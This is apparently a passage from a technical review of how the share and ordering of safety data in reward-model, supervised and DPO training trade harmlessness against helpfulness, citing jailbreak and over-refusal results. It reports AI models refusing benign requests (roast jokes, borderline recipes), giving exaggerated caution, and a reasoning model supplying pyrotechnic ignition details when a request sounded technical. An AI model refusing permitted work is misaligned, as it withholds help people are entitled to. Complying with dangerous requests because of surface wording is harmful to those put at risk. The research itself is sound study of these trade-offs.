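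A reward model that handles both kinds of pairs can still produce an overcautious policy. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

To find out why, Bai and colleagues tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's reward during training, separately for helpfulness and red-team prompts. Its scores rose to the top end of the range in the reward model's training data on red-team prompts, but stayed well inside that range on helpfulness prompts. The policy had over-optimised harmlessness while it could still become more helpful.

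Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to harmlessness being easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can score highly on almost any red-team prompt by recognising that the request is harmful and saying that it can't answer, whereas a helpful reply depends on the details of the question. More red-team pairs of the same kind wouldn't have helped if refusal was already the best reply they contained. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and recommended that others collect harmlessness data by asking workers to pick the better reply. Workers who judged only helpfulness still preferred policies trained for helpfulness alone to policies trained for both.

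### A seven-billion-parameter comparison

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda count theorem, also trained reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, both separately and combined. According to *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), their base model was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tested helpfulness on held-out pairs and harmlessness on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will comply. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts on which the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one.

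| Training pairs | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was trained on all the helpfulness pairs used for the helpfulness-only model, so its loss of 4.4 points comes from interference rather than dilution. Its jailbreak rate was nearly seven times that of the harmlessness-only model. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, and its low jailbreak rate may reflect a general preference for refusals.

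Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The spread is meant to capture disagreement that the response can't explain, such as a difference in labelling criteria. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores after training on helpfulness pairs and 77% after training on harmlessness pairs, but only 53% after training on both. A developer could use this drop to detect mixed criteria in a dataset that doesn't record them. The spread can also make scoring more cautious. In another version, ranking responses by the low end of their ranges reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%.

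### Fifty-four small reward models

The most detailed comparison comes from Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They started from six small language models (up to 1.7 billion parameters), three from the SmolLM2 family and three from the older GPT-2 family. They trained each model separately on the helpfulness pairs, the harmlessness pairs and all of HH-RLHF, with three random seeds per dataset, which produced 54 reward models. They updated every parameter because they also wanted to study the models' internal workings.

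Several of their tests come from the benchmark *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). One part pairs each dangerous request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and the reward model should prefer the refusal. Other parts use XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts. The table gives average accuracies over the six base models.

| Training pairs | Dangerous requests | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
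|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 95.78% | 98.67% | 5.76% |
| Helpfulness only | 0.22% | 11.51% | 91.36% |
| Both | 41.56% | 86.08% | 63.91% |

The mixed models were less accurate on every test than the better of the two specialist models. On dangerous requests, they preferred the harmful answer to the refusal more often than not. An imbalance in the training data probably contributed, because the 161,000 training pairs match the size of the full dataset, in which helpfulness pairs outnumber harmlessness pairs by almost three to one. Weighting harmlessness more heavily, which raised mean accuracy for Bai and colleagues, might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

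The specialists' high scores are a poor standard for judging the mixed models, however. A model that ignored the prompt would have two XSTest accuracies totaling 100%. The total is 104% for the harmlessness-only models and 103% for the helpfulness-only models, so neither kind learned much about which prompts deserve a refusal. The mixed models' total is 150%. Training on both sets left them with lower accuracy on each test than the specialists that scored high on it, but gave them most of their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

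Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, the share of the examples the specialists got right that the mixed model also got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. Full retention is hard to achieve because the two specialists often succeed on opposite examples, and the mixed model would have to combine their successes. Chance also contributes to retention, since a model guessing at random on tests with two options would retain half of what the specialists got right. Retention varied widely between tasks, and was above 0.9 on some easy chat comparisons and about 0.25 on some adversarial instruction tests.

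Harmlessness-only models unexpectedly beat helpfulness-only models on some tests of helpfulness. On a factuality test, they averaged 33%, compared with 28% for the helpfulness-only models, and did better with five of the six base models. The model has to pick the best of several responses in this test, so random guessing scores well below 50%. The difference was much larger on adversarial tests of instruction following, in which a well-written reply answers a slightly different instruction from the one given. On one such set, the harmlessness-only models averaged 65% and the helpfulness-only models 23%.

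Other results suggest a simpler explanation for these gains than positive transfer. On easy chat comparisons between a strong model's answer and a weak one's, the harmlessness-only models chose the strong answer only 18% of the time. They seem to have learned to score impressive-looking replies lower, which helps on tests designed to penalize superficial quality but hurts almost everywhere else. The gains also vanished when the harmlessness pairs were added to the helpfulness pairs instead of replacing them. The mixed models averaged about 28% on factuality and 22% on that adversarial set, almost the same as the helpfulness-only models.

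### What happens inside the models

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind these preferences. A neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part of a network layer. They selected the neurons with the largest activations in each reward model. Most of these were in the later layers. They tested the neurons' importance by ablation, setting their activations to zero and measuring what changed.

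In the harmlessness-only models, ablating the neurons reduced accuracy by 24 points on dangerous requests and raised it by 27 points on XSTest prompts that deserve an answer. In the helpfulness-only models, it raised accuracy by 14 points on dangerous requests and reduced it by 21 points on those XSTest prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

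The ablations don't quite establish the second half of that conclusion. All four changes moved accuracy towards 50%, which would also happen if ablation only weakened the models' preferences. A model that prefers refusals almost everywhere will be more accurate on harmless prompts once its preferences weaken. Tanwar and Atanasova found that ablation moved the scores of both chosen and rejected responses towards zero. The selected neurons do matter, since removing random ones had less effect, though in GPT-2 large removing even the selected neurons made little difference.

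The two specialists relied on many of the same neurons. Of all neurons selected in either specialist, about 50% were selected in both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. In the mixed models, removing these shared neurons reduced average accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing neurons that only one specialist used reduced it by 1.2 points or less. If the two specialists had similar numbers of selected neurons, the shared group was about twice as large as either unshared group, which accounts for part of the difference but not most of it.

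Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether neurons used for both objectives make them work together or conflict. They copied, or "patched", activations from each specialist into the mixed model. A task scored +1 if both specialists' activations moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks, patching the shared neurons gave an average score of −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This supports the idea that the specialists use the same neurons in incompatible ways.

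The average on helpfulness tasks was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons. Both are close to zero, so the experiment gives little reason to think that shared neurons cause the losses on those tasks. The score also counts a tiny change as much as a large one.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), an earlier study of policies, found a similar pattern and did measure the size of the effects. It compared models trained with DPO for safety and for helpfulness, and the two objectives relied on strongly overlapping neurons. Copying the helpfulness model's activations into the safety model at the shared neurons made the safety model more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction made the helpfulness model safer and less helpful. This held in all three sets of results, and helpfulness changed by 1.1 to 9.3 points. These results make a conflict over shared neurons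 more plausible in general, but they don't fill the gap in the reward-model results for helpfulness tasks.

### Does size explain the disagreement?

Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that research on small models alone could mislead people about larger ones. Tanwar and Atanasova's results for individual models allow a partial check of that warning. The held-out HH-RLHF data includes both helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, so without interference the mixed model's accuracy on it should fall between the accuracies of the two specialist models.

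| Base model | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both | Both, on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 15.3% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 35.7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 37.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 44.3% |

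In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model fell short of the weaker specialist by 5.9 points at the smallest size, 3.7 at the middle size and only 0.6 at the largest. Its accuracy on dangerous requests also rose steeply with size. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that interference shrinks as models get larger. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, although the results for GPT-2 large varied a good deal between seeds.

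The choice of test also explains some of the disagreement. The largest SmolLM2 model showed almost no interference on held-out pairs, but it scored 69% on dangerous requests, while its harmlessness-only counterpart scored nearly 100%. Bai and colleagues based their conclusion about mixing on held-out pairs, so they might have missed a similar weakness in their 52-billion-parameter model. They also first trained their reward models on other preference data, which may have made the two objectives easier to learn together.

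Siththaranjan and colleagues' results suggest that increasing model size from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters isn't enough to remove the losses. Yet small models can do well on both objectives with other data and methods. Among the public reward models that Lambert and colleagues tested, ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 93.0% on dangerous requests and 87.2% on XSTest prompts that deserve an answer. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model matched it on dangerous requests but scored only 41.6% on those XSTest prompts. UltraRM, with 13 billion parameters, scored 18.0% on dangerous requests and 94.8% on the XSTest prompts.

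Lambert and colleagues also compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Overall safety accuracy in the Tülu 2 family rose from 73.3% at 7 billion parameters to 83.9% at 70 billion, while in Qwen 1.5 it fell from 74.8% at 7 billion to 72.0% at 72 billion. *RMB* (2024), another benchmark, reports that among strong reward models, those that rank higher on helpfulness tend to rank lower on harmlessness. It gives more credit to the more useful of two equally harmless replies, so blanket refusal shouldn't explain this pattern. Comparisons between finished models can't isolate the effect of mixing, but they suggest that size alone doesn't resolve the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Small size probably explains much of the gap between the two studies on held-out pairs, but much less of the failures on dangerous requests. The largest model in these controlled comparisons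 of mixing is Bai and colleagues', at 52 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much interference remains in today's biggest reward models.

Some developers have avoided the problem by training two reward models. *Llama 2* (2023) cites Bai and colleagues' findings as the reason for using one model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta's team still made helpfulness pairs 10% of the safety model's training data, and found that this improved its accuracy, especially when both responses in a pair were safe and safety labels offered little guidance. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes the same division, with a 70-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and an 8-billion-parameter model for safety. Developers who use two reward models still have to decide how much each score should count when training the policy.

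## Changing the share of safety data in the mix

A reward model only scores responses, so users notice a change in the share of safety data through its effect on the policy. To measure this effect, researchers keep the other training data fixed, train several models with different amounts of safety data, and compare the models on harmful responses, helpfulness and over-refusal.

Most of these dose-response experiments use supervised examples rather than preference pairs. Training on a supervised refusal makes the model more likely to write that refusal, whereas training on a pair only teaches it which of two responses to favour. The same share of safety data could therefore have different effects in the two kinds of training.

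### The first experiments

Meta's team ran an early experiment of this kind, described in *Llama 2* (2023). They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in every mix and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples, so the safety share ran from zero to about 10%. They trained the pretrained model on each mix for two epochs. The paper presents this as part of RLHF but refers to the recipe for supervised training. Every mix contained all the helpfulness data, so dilution can't explain any losses.

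Meta's reward models scored the results. The mean safety score rose steeply with the dose of safety data, while the mean helpfulness score stayed level, which the team attributed to the large amount of helpfulness data. Helpfulness scores on some individual prompts changed much more than the mean. One user asked for spicy jokes for a comedy roast. The model told jokes at the 10% dose but partly refused at 25%, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.48. Another user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, then invited her out for a slice. The model played along at every dose up to 50%. At 100% it turned down the invitation and told the user to be respectful, and the helpfulness score dropped from 0.81 to 0.04. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such changes were, but they suggest that the dose at which the model becomes cautious varies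 from prompt to prompt.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran a similar experiment on a much smaller scale. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, so safety data made up 0.5% to 9% of the mix. The safety prompts came from Anthropic's red-team data, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of which were refusals. Their main results are for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and two other models of 7 and 13 billion parameters behaved similarly.

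A model trained without safety data gave unsafe answers in 44 of its first 50 responses to malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. With 2,000 examples, the model's accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks was within 0.4 points of the original, but it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe XSTest prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts resembling harmful ones.

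The largest doses of safety data in the two experiments were almost the same share of the mix, but Meta's contained about 50 times as many safety examples, so the share alone doesn't fully describe the dose. The wording of the examples also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that training on unsafe questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected less against unsafe instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than training on instructions did.

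### How to read a trade-off curve

Judged by mean scores, Meta's model trained with all the safety data seems the best choice, because it was the safest and no less helpful than the others. False refusals on the ordinary helpfulness test set rose only slightly as the amount of safety data increased, from one to eight, or from 0.006% of prompts to 0.05%.

Meta's team also wrote 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are safe, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe. False refusals on these rose from 15% to 27%. The full-dose model is safer but refuses about 25 more of the 210 prompts, so whether it is better overall depends on how much the developer cares about each kind of error.

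Both measurements can be right. If the model falsely refused only borderline prompts, and refused 27% of those, a rate of 0.05% would mean that about one in 500 helpfulness prompts was borderline. A large effect on rare prompts can therefore barely show up in the results from an ordinary test set. But the lowest borderline rate was 15%, so the extra safety data accounts for less than half of the final 27%.

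Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report enough results in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* to trace the effect of the data mix point by point. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese on 291,223 general examples, then added a separate stage of supervised safety training. Every run of this stage used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 examples of helping with benign requests. They varied only the amount of general data. Raising it from 10% to 60% of the mix lowered the refusals' share from 76% to 34%. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and combined scores.

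| General data | Refusals in the mix | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 | 30% run |
| 30% | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 | – |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 | – |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 | – |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 | 40% run |

The run with 30% general data beats the 10% run because it was just as safe and refused fewer harmless requests. The 40% run likewise beats the 60% run. A developer can therefore discard the 10% and 60% mixes without deciding how much safety matters relative to helpfulness. Choosing among the other three requires that decision, because each step from 30% to 50% gives up some safety for fewer false refusals. Menezes and colleagues recommend 40%.

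With so few test prompts, though, one changed answer can decide which mix dominates. The 95% confidence interval for 14 refusals out of 16 is about 64% to 97%. Menezes and colleagues trained only one model per mix and call the result exploratory. The large drop in false refusals between 10% and 50% general data is probably real, but the differences among the last three rows could easily be chance. Runs with more general data also trained for longer, so the share may not be the only cause of the drop.

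The kind of helpful data may matter as much as the amount. An earlier version had almost the same share of general data as the final model, but 145 helpful examples instead of 280. It refused 8 of the 34 harmless requests, while the final model refused 4. The added data included repeated examples of helping someone in a crisis, which the earlier version had wrongly refused to do. On larger test sets, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

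### Model size and borderline examples

The best evidence on model size comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which compares harmful responses and false refusals in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on different mixes of supervised safety and helpfulness data. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data to be as safe as the 70-billion-parameter ones, and it was harder to keep both error rates low. Meta's team attributes this to larger models being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how much over-refusal would accompany a given level of safety in a large model. The paper doesn't give the shares of safety data behind these results, so they don't show how quickly the problem shrinks with size.

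Meta's team also added borderline prompts with helpful answers to the training data, with a higher ratio in the more challenging risk areas. In the toy policy described earlier, these examples would reduce general caution while refusals maintained the extra caution on harmful prompts. The team concluded that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity.

### Effects on other skills

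A large safety share could also damage unrelated skills, such as mathematics or coding. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, tests this by leaving out the safety data. Prompts about safety and other requests a model should not simply answer made up 110,983 of the 939,344 supervised examples, or 12%. Without the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7.

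Leaving out the safety data hardly changed the model's other skills. None of the 11 other benchmark scores moved by more than 1.9 points, and their average fell by about half a point. The safety data didn't reduce these skills overall and may have helped slightly, although differences this small could be noise. The team calls the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest. That conclusion concerns general skills, which a model can keep while refusing too many borderline requests. The team found that contrasting prompts, which resemble unsafe requests but deserve an answer, helped to prevent over-refusal.

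Interference with safety may be easier to find. When the team removed 100,000 real user conversations instead, the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. The conversations may have taught the model to comply more readily, or they may have diluted the safety data, whose share of the mix rose from 12% to 13% when they were removed.

### When more safety data stops helping

Developers also add safety examples when they train a finished model on a narrow task, because this training can weaken its safeguards. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety examples improved safety less each time, while over-refusal on XSTest kept rising. A small set chosen to cover different kinds of harm and response worked better than adding more examples.

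A larger share of safety data can even make a model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) varied the ratio of safety data from 0 to 0.3 during training on mathematics and other tasks. A ratio of 0.1 worked well. After training on school mathematics, for example, an OLMo 2 model's harmful score on a jailbreak test was 1.67%, compared with 2.94% without safety data. But as the ratio rose from 0.1 towards 0.3, a Llama 3 model's score on the same test increased from 0.86% to 8.07%. The paper suggests that too much added data introduces noise that blurs the model's safety boundaries, but this is still a guess.

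The source of the safety data seems to affect where this reversal begins. *DataRx* (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics mixed with different shares of safety data. Safety got worse as the share of examples from the BeaverTails dataset rose. A small share of examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced harmful responses, but larger shares sometimes increased them again. The safer models generally also refused more harmless requests.

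These results suggest that there is no single best share of safety data. A ratio of 0.1 worked for *GR-SAP*, while Menezes and colleagues preferred a mix in which half the examples were refusals. The *GR-SAP* models already had safeguards to preserve, whereas the Manacá model had refused almost no harmful requests before its safety stage.

### What is known about preference training

No experiment that varies the share of safety preference pairs gives results as detailed as these. Meta's team compared two Llama 2 checkpoints from reinforcement learning, one trained with adversarial prompts and one without. The adversarial prompts improved safety scores and left the distribution of helpfulness scores about the same. For Llama 3, the team used DPO with adversarial, borderline and helpfulness pairs, and again found that the best mix depended on model size. Pairs worked especially well when the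 embeddings of the two responses were very different. This fits the earlier analysis, in which DPO can lower the probability of a chosen response that is too similar to the rejected one.

Safety can decline during preference training even when safety prompts make up a substantial share of the data. They made up about 15% of the pool for *Tulu 3*'s DPO stage, yet the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during that stage, and the 70-billion-parameter model's fell from 94.4 to 89.0. Over the same stage, the smaller model's score for following precise instructions rose from 72.8 to 81.1. The helpfulness pairs may have caused the loss of safety, but showing this would require a run without them.

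Menezes and colleagues tried to make their models safer with DPO three times and failed each time. In one attempt, the model learned to rank refusals above its own harmful responses with nearly 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. A model can learn to rank a refusal above one particular harmful response while still being far more likely to begin its own answer by complying. That attempt made only 153 updates at a low learning rate, so longer training might have worked. Even so, it shows why the effect of the share of safety data on supervised training may be a poor guide to its effect on DPO.

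### Changing the response instead of the share

A developer can also keep the amount of safety data fixed and change how its responses handle unsafe requests. Kim and Kim (2026) did this with supervised examples in *Refuse without Refusal*. They trained several models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, so safety data made up 20% of the mix. The safety responses usually began with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gave a reason. They also made versions of these responses with only the refusal or only the reason, and tested whether the trained models complied with two sets of harmful requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

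| Response in the safety data | Complied with harmful requests | Answered safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% |
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% |

Removing the stock refusal reduced over-refusal by 32 points and raised harmful compliance by at most 4. The sum of the two error rates fell by about half, so the model became much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and in runs with more safety data. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage a model to react to surface features of a prompt, such as the word "shoot". Harmful compliance still rose slightly, but the trade-off is far better than any in the Manacá table.

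OpenAI tested a larger change in reinforcement learning. Its older models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The reasoning model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded more suspicious. Safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, judges the response instead. One reward model scores its safety $s$ and another its helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

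$$r = h \cdot s$$

A fully unsafe answer scores zero, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low because it isn't very helpful. So the best response to a risky request is usually a safe partial answer or a refusal that offers useful alternatives.

In the controlled comparison, OpenAI trained two models similar to its o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions, with the same amount of safety training and the same other data. Human reviewers then compared their responses to 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The safe-completion model was more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, and the rest were ties. On these ratings, the safe-completion model was both safer and more helpful, which suggests that part of the usual trade-off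 comes from teaching models to refuse outright. The experiment tested each method at only one safety share, so it doesn't show whether safe completions would be better at every share.

Results were more mixed when responses to about 9,000 prompts were graded automatically. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A flat refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so some of the gain comes from replacing refusals with advice or alternatives. Gains on benign requests are a better measure of whether the method reduces interference, and they were small. On malicious requests about illicit activity, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe responses, although OpenAI's researchers think the additional failures were probably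 less severe.

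## Training on one objective after another

Sequential training lets developers add new preference pairs without repeating earlier training, but the later pairs may undo some of what the model learned from earlier ones. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with DPO on four datasets, training on two objectives from each dataset in both orders.

They froze the weights of Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion parameters) and trained LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices with about 1% as many parameters as the model. On HH-RLHF, they trained for one pass through up to 9,000 pairs in each stage. After each stage, they scored the model on held-out pairs for both objectives. Every score is relative to the original Llama, so scores from different stages are on the same scale.

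### The effect of one objective on the other

The clearest evidence of interference comes from the models trained on only one objective. On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness pairs from the neutral 50% to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered accuracy on harmlessness pairs to 41.1%. An accuracy of 38.1% means that training shifted the model towards the rejected response on about 62% of helpfulness pairs, though the model may still have preferred the chosen response on many of them.

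What the model learned on one set of prompts must have spread to the other and caused these losses. Dilution can't explain them, because neither model was trained on fewer pairs to make room for the other objective. Contradictory labels can't explain them either, because the two sets contain no reversed pairs and share only 0.86% of their prompts.

The next table shows what happened to the first objective when training moved on to the second. Bhandari and colleagues built preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, which contain ratings of responses on several qualities. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness.

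| Dataset | Order of training | Margin on the first objective | Accuracy on the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
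| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness after helpfulness removed 68.8% of the helpful margin, while training in the reverse order removed 23.6% of the harmless margin. Harmlessness training lowered the helpful margin by almost the same amount in the original model (0.51) as in the model that had just trained on helpfulness (0.50), so the loss seems to be the usual side effect of harmlessness pairs rather than forgetting caused by training on them second. In the reverse order, helpfulness training lowered the harmless margin less than it did in the original model (0.22 compared with 0.36).

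The two orders also produced similar final models. Training on harmlessness first gave 61.4% accuracy on harmlessness and 57.8% on helpfulness, compared with 59.7% and 55.4% for the reverse order. Differences this small on 1,000 test pairs could be due to chance.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, by contrast, the harmless margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93 during helpfulness training. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which makes the preference easy to learn. Its helpfulness pairs mostly have benign chosen responses, and training on them alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%. Harmlessness training did interfere with later helpfulness training, as helpfulness accuracy reached 67.3% after helpfulness training alone but only 58.7% when harmlessness training came first. Measuring only how much the model forgets the first objective would miss this loss.

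On UltraFeedback, training on either instruction-following or honesty improved accuracy on the other. Training on instruction-following alone gave higher accuracy on the honesty pairs (84.3%) than training on honesty did (82.4%). The two sets of labels probably reward much the same general quality, so this result is weak evidence of what would happen with pairs that teach a model to admit ignorance or correct a user.

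### Gains and losses within one average

An average can stay level while many individual preferences change. To check for this, Bhandari and colleagues calculated a different kind of margin for each pair: the policy's average log-probability per token for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. They sorted the pairs by this margin after the first stage, split them into quarters, and measured how much the margin changed on average in each quarter during the second stage.

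| First objective, then second | Weakest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |

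When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the strongest helpfulness preferences weakened most. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, because pairs selected for unusually high margins tend to have smaller margins when measured again. Regression to the mean can't explain the results on PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, where the strongest preferences gained most.

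An average can hide losses on individual pairs. When verbosity training followed coherence training on HelpSteer2, the average per-token margin on coherence rose slightly, even though 57% of the pairs got worse. The direction of the change also depends on the type of margin, as the average DPO margin for coherence fell by 22% in the same run.

### Why the gradients look unrelated

Bhandari and colleagues thought gradient conflict might explain the losses. At intervals during the second stage, they compared the gradient from the current training batch with the gradient from a fixed batch of pairs for the earlier objective. The average angle was between 88.4° and 90.4° in all eight runs, including those with clear losses. By the first-order formula, steps at nearly right angles to the earlier objective's gradient should barely affect that objective. The team therefore doubts that direct opposition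 is the main cause and suggests drift or an imbalance in signal strength instead.

Drift would mean that many small updates gradually change internal features that the earlier objective depends on, even though each update has almost no effect on that objective by itself. This could happen, for example, in the neurons that Tanwar and Atanasova found were used for both objectives. If drift is the cause, mixing some of the earlier pairs back in should help.

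Signal imbalance would mean that one set of pairs teaches a much stronger preference than the other. This fits PKU-SafeRLHF, where the harmless margin after one stage was more than 20 times the helpful margin. A developer could then train less on the stronger objective. Imbalance is a poor explanation for HH-RLHF, where the two margins after one stage were similar.

The evidence against gradient conflict is weaker than the angles suggest. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and in a space of 84 million parameters, noise pushes almost any measured angle towards 90°. The gradients from two batches of helpfulness pairs might also be nearly at right angles, but Bhandari and colleagues don't report that comparison. Harmlessness training also reduced the helpful margin by about half as much as it raised the harmless margin, which is a large side effect for gradients that are truly at right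 angles.

They also report that the adapter moved in the second stage at nearly 90° to the first-stage adapter. This adds very little evidence, because a LoRA adapter starts with random values. With the software's default settings, those values alone would give the adapter a length of about 48.9, and the measured lengths after the first stage were 48.8 to 49.4. The first-stage adapter's direction was therefore almost entirely random, and later movement would be nearly perpendicular to it whatever the model had learned. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats gradient interference as one of several causes of losses between stages, and reports better trade-offs after removing the overlapping part of each safety update.

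All of these results come from one model, one random seed, adapter training and scores on existing responses.

### Order effects in generated text

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and UltraFeedback for helpfulness, one after the other, in both orders. They then scored responses that the model itself generated. A safety classifier judged its responses to harmful requests, and a language model compared answers given to ordinary prompts to produce a helpfulness win rate.

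| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| Both mixed together | 56.2% | 71.1% |

Order mattered much more here than in the HH-RLHF experiment, and each final model leaned towards the objective it was trained on last. Mixing the data gave almost the same result as training on harmlessness first, and the repair that mixing allows in theory brought no visible advantage. The 56.5% figure needs some caution because *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives 66.5% in one table for what appears to be the same run.

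*OrthAlign* also includes a third stage, for truthfulness. When the helpfulness data came from HelpSteer2, 71.2% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless after the harmlessness and helpfulness stages. After truthfulness training, that share fell to 51.9%, while the helpfulness win rate rose from about 60% to 72.9%. The truthfulness pairs came from the same general rating datasets as the helpfulness pairs, so they may have taught the model to be more helpful and compliant as well as more truthful.

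Safety lasted much better in an experiment on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using DPO and LoRA. The 144 tasks used simulated tools, and half were held out for testing in each run. Most were legitimate requests that a careless agent could handle dangerously. One was a request to increase a patient's dose of diabetes medicine, with no amount given. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed a dose and overwrote the patient's record, and afterwards it asked what the new dose should be.

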